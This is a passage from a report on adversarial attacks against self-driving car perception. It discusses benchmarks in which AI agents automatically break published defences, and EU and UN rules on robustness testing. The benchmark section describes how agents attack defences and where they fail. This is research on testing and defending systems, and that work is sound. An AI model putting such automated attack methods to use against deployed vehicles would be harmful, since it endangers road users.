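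The rate of discovery is also unlikely to be constant, because it depends on how many people are looking, how skilled they are and whether they have access to the system. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) points to rapid growth in the number of papers on adversarial robustness, but suggests that the field may be running out of valuable scientific problems. These two trends would have opposite effects on the rate.

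One discovery can also cast doubt on many earlier findings at once. After OpenAI showed how to optimise a pattern over many views, every earlier attack failure caused by a changing viewpoint became doubtful as evidence of safety. If a carmaker has ten negative results that all depend on the same obstacle, one paper could invalidate all ten.

### AI systems that look for attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion is now out of date too. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. It contains 51 working versions of defences from research papers and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

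In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break 51 defences, using the defences' research code. An agent received a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change each pixel. It broke the defence if it cut accuracy to less than half of what the defence achieved on ordinary images. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51.

Much of the difficulty was in handling the code. The agent got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could run properly, and obtained usable gradients for 22. When a defence hid its gradients, the agent never worked out how to get around this, although human experts had been doing so since 2018. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have.

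So old software happened to hinder AI attackers in early 2025. Relying on it to protect the cars now on the road would be unwise, because language models have become much better at programming since then.

The scores had already improved by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences from research papers, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Together, the strongest agents broke 37% of these defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

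The percentages may be inflated because researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and a model might have learned about those attacks in training. But giving a model the published attack paper did not help it much in the earlier experiments. The team also warns that it may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them, so an agent's success does not prove that the original defence is broken.

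More recent AI agents have designed new attacks instead of only applying known ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that their algorithms for attacking language models outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The agents mainly recombined and tuned existing ideas, but that may be enough to break many defences, since Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques to defeat all 13 defences they tested.

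Automation could make a negative result go out of date much faster than it would if the rate of discovery stayed constant. If a vulnerable system's weakness has a constant discovery rate of 0.1 per year, there is a 61% chance that it will still be unknown after five years. If the rate starts at 0.1 but doubles every year, the chance is only 1%.

No one has measured such a doubling for attacks on cars, and the experiments with AI agents did not involve cars. The agents attacked software they could run thousands of times, with full knowledge of how it worked. Someone who attacks a commercial car has to print a sign, put it up and drive past it. An agent could speed up the design of each pattern and suggest what to try next, but the road tests would still take time. Automated research will therefore probably overturn claims about public models sooner than claims about commercial cars, although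 that difference largely disappears if an attacker extracts a car's software.

Defenders can use the same tools. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should, at minimum, have to withstand automated attack research. This would be cheap for a carmaker, since the agents in the March 2025 experiments cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. A carmaker could also run such agents on each version of its AI model before releasing it.

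But after finding a weakness, the manufacturer must still fix it without making the car worse at recognising ordinary signs, and then get the fix to cars already on the road. Better tools will probably help the next model of car more than one sold ten years ago.

### European and UN rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is one of the few legal provisions to mention adversarial examples by name. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI used in certain sensitive areas and as a safety component in some regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have appropriate robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

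Article 15's reference to the whole lifecycle is appropriate because the threat grows while the product stays the same. But the article sets no test, and instead requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying these requirements and is intended to help those writing the missing standards.

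Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the requirements. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another delay even if the standards are still unfinished.

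Even then, Article 15 will not bind carmakers directly. Motor vehicles are in a group of products with their own safety laws, listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* applies only a few of the Act's articles to high-risk AI in these products, and Article 15 is not among them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules.

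The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. That condition makes sense for weaknesses introduced by a redesign, but a better attack can make an old system unsafe without any change to its design, and the exemption would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

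UN Regulation 155, which the EU and many other countries use when approving vehicles, requires car manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and to keep monitoring for attacks, new threats and vulnerabilities after the cars are sold. A manufacturer that takes this duty seriously should notice when researchers publish a better attack.

Manufacturers may not treat a sticker on a road sign as a cybersecurity problem, since the attacker never touches the car. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao argues that existing rules focus on the vehicle and its components and largely neglect threats from its surroundings.

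Neither Article 15 nor Regulation 155 specifies which adversarial examples a company must try, how skilled the testers must be, how many failed attempts count as a pass or how often to repeat the tests. A company could therefore try a few old attacks once, without adapting them, and present the result as evidence of robustness. An authority might reject that evidence, but the rules give it no fixed standard to apply.

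A fixed interval for repeating the tests would be hard to justify. If a regulator wanted no more than a 10% chance that researchers had found a working attack on a vulnerable car since its last test, the rates compatible with the 148-day reversal would put the interval anywhere between four days and 20 months. A more practical rule would require a new test whenever someone publishes an attack that defeats a similar system, and also after a longer fixed interval in case an attack goes unpublished.
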